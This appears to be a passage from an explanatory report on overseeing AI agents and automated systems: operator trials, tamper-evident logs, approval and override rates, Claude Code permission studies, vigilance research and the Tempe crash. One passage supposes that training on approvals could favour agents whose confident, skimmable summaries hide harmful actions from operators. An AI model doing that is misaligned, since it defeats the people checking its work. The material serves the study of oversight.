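With 10 operators, 100 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 10.9, or about 92. A recognition rate of 70 percent that seemed accurate to within 3 points either way is then accurate only to within 9 or so. Collecting ten times as many decisions from the same ten people would raise the effective number only to 99, whereas spreading the original 1,000 decisions over 100 operators would raise it to 526. (The calculation matters if the company wants to know about operators in general. If these ten are the only people who will ever do the job, the company can learn about them from more of their decisions.)

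A correlation of 0.1 may even be too low. In the heart sound experiment, each person classified ten sounds per block, so chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of roughly 12 points in the first block and 16 in the last. The actual standard deviations were 11 and 25 points. A rough calculation from the last block gives a correlation of nearly 0.2. Differences between the participants that hardly showed while the AI worked became large when it failed. A company that tests its operators only while the tool is working may therefore think they are interchangeable until it malfunctions.

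A better trial has every operator work both with the tool and without it. The company could take recorded agent actions that its engineers have already established as harmful or harmless and divide them into two equally difficult sets. Half the operators would judge the first set with the tool's flags and scores and the second set as a plain list, and the other half would do the reverse. Within each half, some would start with the tool and some without, so that practice and tiredness did not favour either condition. The company would then compare each operator's results with and without the tool, which cancels out differences in general skill.

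This crossed design still needs many operators, because a tool may help some people and distract others. The average effect over ten people could come mostly from two of them. The company should report each operator's change as well as the average.

Medicine has long faced this problem because the result of an operation depends on the surgeon as well as the procedure. CONSORT, the standard for reporting randomised trials, has an extension for nonpharmacologic treatments such as surgery and physiotherapy. Researchers who follow it report who was eligible to give the treatment, how many patients each provider treated, and how the analysis allowed for patients who shared a provider. Those who follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for early clinical studies of AI decision support, give similar detail about the people who use the AI, including their training, how closely they followed its intended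 use, and how they improved with practice. A study can meet both standards and still have too few operators, but readers will be able to see that. A company that says its system stops 57 percent of harmful actions could publish the same details about its operators.

### Skills that fade

Even a good trial measures operators as they are at the time, and the job may change them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The EDPS quotes her conclusion that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". She also observed, in a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), that the people monitoring automated systems in her day had once done the work by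 hand, and that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, and argue that overseeing them weakens the skills that oversight requires. An operator who only approves and blocks commands gets less practice writing them and working out why one failed. People who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire those skills. Experienced people also seem to take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

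Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper with no new data, and some of its evidence is only loosely related to supervision. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which differs from checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep track of. This is a good reason to expect the job to be harder, but it doesn't show how quickly operators lose skill, or whether operators who also do other technical work lose any.

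The possibility still matters for anyone relying on an old figure. If the operator's recognition rate at the software company fell from 70 to 60 percent over a few years and everything else stayed the same, the system would stop 49 percent of harmful actions instead of 57, but the tool's own performance figures would not change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that operators regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. At the software company, the operator might spend a day a week writing and running database commands by hand. That would leave less time for reviewing flags, so the company would need a second operator or fewer flags.

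Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the agents themselves could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Even operators who had lost none of their skill would then recognise fewer harmful actions, because those actions would be harder to spot. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it. A company can guard against it by having someone independently check a sample of approvals before using any of them for training.

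## What logs and decision records show about operators

A company needs a record of an operator's approvals before anyone can check a sample of them. Software can keep this record cheaply, and managers can easily turn it into figures such as decisions per hour. Those figures are good evidence of what the operator did, but much weaker evidence of how well.

### What an entry should contain

A minimal log entry for the deletion of a customer table would read "deletion approved, 3:40 pm". An investigator with only this entry would not know who approved the deletion or what that person had seen before approving it.

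Each entry should therefore name a person whose identity the company has verified, for example through a personal login and a physical security key. It should also state the authority the person used, such as an ordinary permission or an emergency one that skips the usual second approval. An investigator would want to look harder at a deletion approved under an emergency permission.

The company should also save a copy of what the operator's screen showed, not just a link to the alert, because a software update may change how old alerts look. If the saved copy lacks the table's name, the operator can't have read it there, and the alert is at least partly to blame.

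A log entry needs to record when the alert arrived, when the operator opened it and when they decided. If it records only the time of the decision, a reviewer can't tell a four-second decision from a ten-minute one. The operator should also give a reason when deciding. A reason written a week later, when everyone knows, for example, that a table held live data, is more likely to be a defence of the decision.

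The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises replies to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority. Respondents suggest an extra field where people can log that they disagree with an algorithm. They want outside supervisors to be able to trace how a decision was made. The field would be most useful where operators lack the power to block anything, because it would distinguish those who recognised the harm from those who missed it.

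Finally, the company should record every change to the tool's settings, including the old and new values and who made and approved the change. Such a record would show that the queue fell from 200 flags to 40 because the operator raised the threshold. It should be kept separate from the tool's other logs, so that one setting can't switch off both a filter and the record that it was off, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

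### A three-entry hash chain

Anyone who can edit a log can change its past entries. A hash chain is a common way to make a log tamper-evident. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces hashes of 64 letters and digits. The invented hashes below have four characters.

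Suppose the log has three entries. Entry 1 is the approval of the customer table's deletion, entry 2 is a blocked command, and entry 3 is the change of threshold. The software calculates a hash for each entry from its text and the hash before it:

hash 1 = hash of (entry 1) = a41c

hash 2 = hash of (entry 2 and a41c) = 7be0

hash 3 = hash of (entry 3 and 7be0) = 19f3

Suppose the operator changes "approved" to "blocked" in entry 1. Anyone who recalculates the first hash gets, say, 5d02 instead of a41c, which exposes the change. The operator could try to hide it by replacing a41c with 5d02, but then hash 2 would no longer match, because the software calculated it from a41c. If the operator replaced hash 2 as well, hash 3 would no longer match.

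An operator who controls the whole log can recalculate all three hashes in a fraction of a second, producing a consistent chain that ends in a different hash, such as c886. The forgery can be detected only if someone else has kept a note that the chain ended in 19f3. With the same note, that person could also detect the deletion of entry 3, which would leave a valid two-entry chain ending in 7be0.

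The latest hash must therefore go to someone the operator doesn't control, such as an auditor or a customer. They can hold it without seeing confidential data, because nobody can read the entries from the hash. If the employer might also want to rewrite the log, the holder should be outside the company. If the company sends the hash only once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries without being detected.

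A mismatch proves that somebody altered the log, but not who did it or what the original entry was. A holder who has kept every hourly hash can find the first hour that no longer matches, but needs a separate copy of the log to recover the original text.

### What an intact log leaves out

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was made, or whether something happened that was never recorded. If an agent runs outside the monitoring tool, or a manager gives an instruction in the corridor, the chain remains intact. The company can find some missing entries by comparing the log with a record from another system. If the database's log lists 31 deletions on a day when the monitoring tool recorded 30 approvals, someone needs to explain the difference.

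If two operators share a login, the log records both people's decisions under the same name. A 14-hour run of decisions with no break might suggest sharing, but two people who split an ordinary shift would leave no such sign. Personal security keys make sharing harder, though an operator can still lend a key or leave a screen unlocked.

And a saved copy of the screen still doesn't show whether the operator read it.

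The AI Act's logging duties do little to fill these gaps. Under Article 12, providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides differently. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, and the software company's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

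For systems that identify people at a distance from features such as their faces, the Act requires logs to include who verified the results. The general logging duty does not explicitly require a record of the operator's identity or reasons. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and a company that kept only six months of logs would have lost the first five months of evidence by the time it noticed such a lapse.

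### Seconds per decision

Decision times are among the easiest figures to get from a log. A very short time can prove that the operator didn't read the material, but a long time is weak evidence that they did, since they may have been doing something else.

Sometimes the workload alone shows that proper review is impossible. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the hypothetical example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. Even with no other duties, that person would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

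The best-known real case comes from Cigna, an American insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's internal records. An algorithm called PxDx flagged claims for tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at the average speed.

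Laws and regulations in many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors using Cigna's PxDx system did not see patient records, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

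The decision times are strong evidence that doctors weren't assessing patients' files, because nobody can open and assess a file in 1.2 seconds and because people who had worked at Cigna described the same practice. The times don't show how many denials were wrong. The former executive who developed the system said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. An outside reviewer overturned one denial, of a $350 vitamin D test, after a second Cigna doctor had upheld it. The number of successful appeals would be a poor guide to the number of wrong denials, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

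The records also show more about the employer than about any one doctor. Cigna designed the process and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases, on which a doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. Two members of Cigna health plans later sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reported that they alleged Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

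The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect people. Under official guidelines quoted by the AEPD, a company can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence that its reviewers had the knowledge and power to reach a different result, and a log with a person's name beside each decision doesn't show that.

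*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, does not set a minimum number of seconds for review because the right amount of time depends on the context. This seems right, since four seconds may be plenty for a command that deletes a temporary file but far too little for one that deletes a customer table. The company should therefore compare review times for similar kinds of action.

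### Two operators with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of actions that the operator rejects or changes. It relates more directly to the operator's decisions than speed does, but it doesn't show whether those decisions were right. Suppose ten of a day's 200 actions are harmful. An operator who blocks exactly those ten has an override rate of 5 percent, and so does one who blocks ten at random. The second operator catches an average of one harmful action every two days, and on about six days in ten catches none.

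An engineer could easily tell the two operators apart by checking what they blocked. In a sample of five blocks from each, all of the first operator's would be harmful actions, and probably none of the second's would be. The override rate can't replace this check, because the right rate depends on how many of the actions are harmful, which the company doesn't know.

Approval rates from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leave much about its operators unknown. In what was then its standard mode, the agent asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97 percent, but the company doesn't explain whether it calculated both figures in the same way.

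Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. It could equally mean that most requests were harmless, which the company accepts is probably true. If 97 of every 100 requests were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent. The company also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people push back when they pay attention, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, and most of the rejected plans may have been safe.

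The rate also leaves out everything users had exempted from review, so a user who exempts all the riskiest commands and carefully reads the rest could have an excellent record. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

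Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In a session of 50 requests, one decision changes the approval rate by only two percentage points, so a tester who missed the dangerous command could have almost the same approval rate as one who caught it.

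The study is good evidence that a routine approval screen can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and developers protecting their own projects may well do better than 13.6 percent. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, even if they didn't know on what, and that would normally make people more careful. Another limit is that Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check that it sells as part of its product.

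### Dealing the cases at random

When the right block rate is unknown, comparing operators' rates doesn't reliably show who is stricter, because they may review different actions. If one operator blocks 8 percent of actions and another blocks 5 percent, the first may be stricter. But if the first works at night, when agents run large clean-up jobs, that queue may contain more dangerous deletions.

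The same difficulty affects another comparison in Anthropic's August post. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who approved actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier, which would partly explain the gap.

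For a fair comparison of operators, software should assign each flagged action at random to one of those on duty. Each operator then receives the same mix of easy and hard cases on average, so a lasting difference in their rates must come from the operators or their working conditions. If operators can pass awkward cases to a colleague, the log should keep the original assignment. Otherwise, those who pass on the most cases will look better than they are.

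Even when actions are assigned to operators at random, one day of records is too little to compare them, because daily counts vary by chance. An operator who reviews 200 actions a day and blocks 5 percent on average will block between 4 and 16 on most days. Over a month of 20 working days, that operator would block about 200 of 4,000 actions, and a colleague with a true rate of 8 percent would block about 320. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The gap doesn't show which operator is better, because the first may be missing harmful actions or the second may be stopping harmless ones.

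Averages can also hide differences in how one operator treats different people. Respondents to the Dutch consultation describe "selective automation bias", in which someone follows the algorithm for one group but relies on their own judgment for another. A benefits officer might override 5 percent of decisions overall, but 9 percent for native speakers and 1 percent for immigrants. Calculating each group's rate separately would reveal the difference, and checking a sample of cases from each group would show whether the circumstances justified that difference.

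Random allocation also helps identify drift, a gradual change in how an operator decides. Suppose one operator's override rate falls from 5 to 3 percent over six months. The agents may have improved, someone may have changed the threshold, or the operator may have stopped reading. The settings record would show a threshold change. If the rate has also fallen among colleagues who receive the same random mix of cases, the most likely explanation is that the cases changed, although pressure from a shared manager could have the same effect. If only one operator's rate has fallen, the manager should talk to that person and check some of their approvals.

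The company can also send some actions to two operators, neither of whom sees the other's answer. Their overall agreement rate can be high even if they often disagree about which actions to block. Suppose they review the same 200 actions and each blocks 10, but only five of those are blocked by both. They both approve 185, so they agree on 190 of the 200, or 95 percent. But they agree on only a third of the 15 actions that at least one of them blocks.

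Two operators who each blocked 5 percent of actions at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, because both approve nearly everything. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree on everything:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two operators agree on 95 percent of decisions but would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Low agreement shows that at least one operator is often wrong, or that the company hasn't explained clearly enough what it wants them to block. Operators who agree closely may still both be wrong, since two people with the same training may overlook the same things.

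### When operators know what the company counts

All these figures become less reliable once operators have a reason to improve them. If the software company required an override rate of 5 percent as proof that its operators were alert, the operators could reach it by blocking ten actions at random. If it rewarded short queues, they could keep the queues short by approving everything.

Recording operators' changes can discourage them from using their judgment. When Poland's employment service introduced an algorithm to sort job seekers, the handbook told advisors that the system recorded every change they made. According to research cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a trainer also warned staff not to correct the results because the ministry would check, and they would "have to explain themselves". Advisors rarely went against the algorithm, and they risked little by accepting a wrong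 result.

A company can reduce this effect by asking for reasons on some randomly chosen approvals as well as on blocks, so that operators can't be sure of avoiding questions by agreeing with the machine. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that operators should not be punished for a mistake when they override an algorithm, although the organisation should still be able to assess the quality of their work. It also warns that monitoring can have a chilling effect, which organisations can help prevent through the way they monitor staff and explain the monitoring to them. Operators still have an incentive to look good, so the company should treat an odd figure as a reason to examine some decisions and avoid tying pay to the figure.

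### Two sets of guidance

The European and Dutch privacy regulators both recommend keeping figures on operators, but they emphasise different things. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from 2026, is a self-assessment for EU institutions. The EDPS asks them to measure operators' average reaction time, document how often operators agree with the system, and record and analyse every override. It also suggests tracking indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and reporting regularly to management. Other items cover conditions that affect these figures, including a maximum workload per shift.

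The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mostly poses questions for organisations in its draft. It describes the override rate as a simple measure that can start further investigation, and gives more attention to how daily quotas, fear of blame and monitoring itself affect people. The authority published a final version in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version also calls for continued monitoring through measures such as override rates. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the document as practical help for organisations.

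The EDPS list is more useful for deciding what to collect, and the Dutch text for deciding how to interpret it. Their advice conflicts most over the override rate. Once managers regularly receive it as a performance indicator, they are likely to want it to rise or fall, but nobody can know which is right without checking the decisions. The error detection rate is a better indicator, but calculating it requires cases with known answers. The EDPS asks for an analysis of every override, but approvals need analysis too. Otherwise, a company could repeat the Polish mistake of examining people only when they disagree with the machine.

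The EDPS does suggest a way to examine both. It asks institutions to sample their decision logs at a set rate, such as 10 percent, and to include different kinds of outcome. At the software company, 10 percent would be 20 decisions a day. For the operator who misses two harmful actions a day and blocks 27 actions in total, a random sample of 20 would contain neither miss on 81 percent of days. Over a month, the samples would include about four of the 40 misses, enough to show a problem but too few to measure it precisely.

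A plain random sample would also contain fewer than three blocked actions a day on average. The company could draw five from the 27 blocks and 15 from the 173 approvals to learn about false alarms faster. It would then have to weight the results, because each sampled approval would represent about 11.5 approvals and each sampled block 5.4 blocks.

The company should draw the sample after the operator has decided, so that nobody can take extra care over the chosen cases. The reviewer should reach a view on each case before seeing what the operator did, and needs enough time to look things up or call the developer. Checking 20 decisions a day at ten minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes. Companies may be tempted to skip this work and just store the records, as Uber largely did with the video of its test drivers before the fatal crash in Tempe.

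## Checking whether an operator is paying attention

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a camera pointed at its safety driver, so Uber could have checked where she was looking on any trip. A camera can show which way someone's eyes are pointing and whether they are closing. Attention has to be inferred from these signs, which is harder in an office than in a car.

### Why watching gets worse

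Even willing people find it hard to watch for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force, published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and looked for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped. (So did amphetamines, for a while.)

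The decline can start much sooner. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), participants in two experiments did a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Different performance measures began to decline at different times, especially when the signals came quickly. The results gave some support to three explanations: the work overloads people, it gives them too little to do, and they increasingly feel their effort would be better spent elsewhere. If all three are right, a company can't protect an operator's attention just by shortening the queue. However, a 12-minute laboratory task provides little evidence about how long a shift should be.

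Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research and describes two ways people can come to report fewer targets. They may become less able to tell targets from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), or they may still see the difference but want more evidence before they respond (a shift in criterion).

Suppose the software company finds that its operator blocks 80 percent of harmful actions and 10 percent of harmless ones in the first hour of a shift. Sensitivity, written d′, is

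d′ = z(share of harmful actions blocked) − z(share of harmless actions blocked)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Here d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. In the last hour, the operator blocks only 60 percent of harmful actions. If the share of harmless actions blocked has also fallen, from 10 to 3 percent, d′ is 2.13. The operator can still tell the two apart but has become more reluctant to block anything. If the operator still blocks 10 percent of harmless actions, d′ has dropped to 1.53, and they really are worse at recognising harm.

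An operator who misses more actions over time may have become reluctant to block, or less able to tell which actions should be blocked. Clearer instructions or more support for people who block might correct reluctance, while a loss of sensitivity is a better reason to send the operator home. The number of missed actions can't show which has happened, because it can be the same in both cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize much earlier research for relying on that number, and add that many common laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to separate the two explanations reliably. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), some researchers now attribute much of the decline to shifts in criterion (how readily people report a problem), driven by motivation and effort. If they are right, some of what looks like exhaustion is a change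 in how people choose to respond. The company could use planted cases to test which explanation fits its own operator.

### Thirty-nine minutes in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the Tempe operator's attention almost second by second. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers 39 minutes on public roads, and the car was moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

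The operator looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Her final look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

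The car gave the operator almost no help. Its sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as one, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The EDPS warns that people can deal with unforeseen situations only if they have enough time to react, and anyone relying on this alarm had none.

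Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply before hitting it.

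Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other using a laptop to note unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet for entering the notes and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work but concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

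Nothing in the operator's personnel record would have worried a manager. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Nobody had disciplined or reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so a rule requiring more breaks would probably not have prevented the crash.

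Uber could have learned more from the footage. Managers said they made spot checks, but these were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, and the company kept no record of how often they happened. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Those cases should have led Uber to suspect that others were doing the same, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

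The NTSB found that the probable cause was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not decide legal liability.

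The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. It also called the 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions can be true if a car that drives itself well makes watching television feel safe. But they suggest different remedies, because a rested, well-trained operator can still choose to watch a show, and a phone ban does little for an operator who looks at the road while their mind wanders.

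### From a camera to an alarm

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Most attention monitors follow the same sequence: a sensor measures the body, a rule turns the measurement into an estimate of inattention, and the system responds.

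Each kind of sensor measures something other than attention itself. A camera can estimate gaze direction from the position of the eyes and head, though glare, dark glasses or an awkward angle can spoil the estimate. It can also measure how often and how long the eyelids close, a sign of sleepiness, but a person looking down may appear to have closed eyes. A sensor in a steering wheel can detect hands, but a driver can keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. Uber told its operators to hover their hands above the wheel, so a contact sensor would have flagged operators who followed that instruction.

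Gaze measurements also have to be interpreted alongside other evidence. The Tempe operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, which would have been part of her job. Her phone was outside the camera's view, so investigators had to compare the video with the tablet's data, which showed no activity at the time, and with records from a video service, which showed a programme streaming for the whole trip.

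The rule usually involves a threshold, which determines what the system misses. Of the operator's 23 looks away in the last three minutes, seven lasted at least three seconds and the longest lasted 6.9. An alarm set at three seconds would have sounded seven times and missed the other 16 looks, while one set at seven seconds would not have sounded at all. A rule that added up the time spent looking away in each minute could catch frequent short looks, but it might also flag a driver who was properly checking mirrors and side streets.

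Even a correct warning can come too late. During the final look, a three-second alarm would have sounded about three seconds before impact. The car needed about two seconds to stop, so the operator would have had about one second to look up, understand what she saw and brake. The earlier alarms would probably have been more useful, because they might have prompted her to put the phone away or a supervisor to call her.

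If a warning fails, the system can sound a louder one, alert someone else or stop the work. But people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, and stopping a car in a traffic lane is itself dangerous. Stopping is easier in an office. If the software company's operator has fallen asleep, the tool can hold every flagged action until someone else takes over. It must not release them after an hour if nobody has looked, as it does now.

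### Eyes on the screen

Drivers and desk operators can both look at a hazard without taking it in. Gaze is still a useful sign of attention in a car, because the dangers are mostly on the road and a driver who looks away for five seconds can't see them. An operator reviewing agent actions has more reason to look away from the screen. Someone staring out of the window may be working out why an agent wants to delete a table, and someone on the phone may be asking the developer.

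The research on vigilance also fits desk work less closely. In Mackworth's test, a double step was over in a moment and could not be seen again, whereas a held command stays on the screen until the operator decides. The operator at the software company is therefore more likely to read an alert carelessly than to miss it. Someone watching a live feed of agent activity, with no commands held for a decision, would be much more like Mackworth's participants.

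Eye tracking could add some information to the log. In the customer table case, it might show that the operator never looked near the table's name, which would be strong evidence that they didn't read it. If they did look at the name, they could still have been thinking about something else. Decision times have the same weakness. An ordinary webcam may also be too imprecise to show which line of a command the operator is looking at.

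Remote assistants, who help driverless taxis from a control room, fall somewhere between the two. A car may be waiting in traffic for an answer, so the company should know at once if an assistant has left the desk or fallen asleep. But an assistant who looks at the video and misjudges the scene would pass any gaze check. The company would learn more about that kind of error by reviewing the assistant's advice than by filming their face.

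### Emotions, fatigue and the AI Act

A vendor might offer to score an operator's boredom, frustration or stress as well as tracking their gaze. In the EU, this could be illegal, because Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The postponement of the rules on high-risk systems doesn't delay it.

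The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they define broadly to include facial expressions, voice, eye movements and the way a person types. The software company therefore could not use an operator's typing rhythm to detect anger. The ban would not cover an AI system that inferred anger from the words in the operator's reason box, because written content is not biometric data, though the operator might find that system just as intrusive.

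The Act treats fatigue differently from emotions because it classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain. The Commission gives the example of a system that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers and suggests a break to prevent an accident. One scientific objection to emotion recognition is that expressions vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person, so the systems can be unreliable and discriminatory. Fatigue systems can also be wrong, but the distinction is reasonable because drooping eyelids are a more direct sign of sleepiness than a frown is of anger, and a fatigue alert has an obvious, limited use.

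The boundary is also less clear than it looks from the examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that tiredness and pain produce expressions that can be mistaken for emotions. It also says it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. An employer that buys a fatigue camera with an optional "mood" score would be wise to have the vendor remove the score.

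Attention is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a school may track where students look during an online exam, because this does not infer emotions, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. By analogy, an employer could probably record whether an operator's eyes were on the screen, but would take a serious risk by using facial expressions to score the operator's engagement. The guidelines are not binding, and courts may draw the line elsewhere. The guidelines also extend the ban to inferring intentions, although Article 5 mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers this unsettled.

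The safety exception would rarely help a desk-based employer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission limits it to protecting life and health, so it does not cover protecting property or preventing fraud. The employer must show an explicit need, limit the system's use and scale, and not reuse the data for other purposes. General monitoring of stress does not qualify. A hospital might qualify when monitoring staff who supervise automated insulin delivery, but the software company could not qualify just to protect its customer table.

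Data protection law applies even to monitoring that the AI Act allows. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop. The authority said the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately because employees were in a subordinate position. For the same reason, an operator's agreement to be monitored by webcam may mean little if they could lose their job for refusing.

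Employers should therefore consult workers before installing cameras. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but an employer can inform workers without listening to them. Operators know which alarms would interrupt useful work, and consultation lets them say so while the employer can still change the thresholds.

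### Whether to watch the operator

The case for monitoring is strongest where a few seconds of inattention can kill someone. The Tempe operator looked down so often that a supervisor watching a few minutes of the trip could hardly have missed it. An alert could have protected both her and the pedestrian from the consequences of her behaviour. The NTSB concluded that real-time monitoring and a second operator began to address Uber's failures of oversight, though that judgement does not measure how many crashes the changes prevented.

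Critics can reply that the employer creates much of the problem. The NTSB itself says research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that gives someone this job, alone and for hours, and then films their face holds the worker responsible for how the job was designed. Uber described its new system as a coaching tool, but a supervisor who receives a report every time an operator looks away can easily use it for discipline too. And an operator who knows that a camera is measuring gaze may concentrate on looking at the screen.

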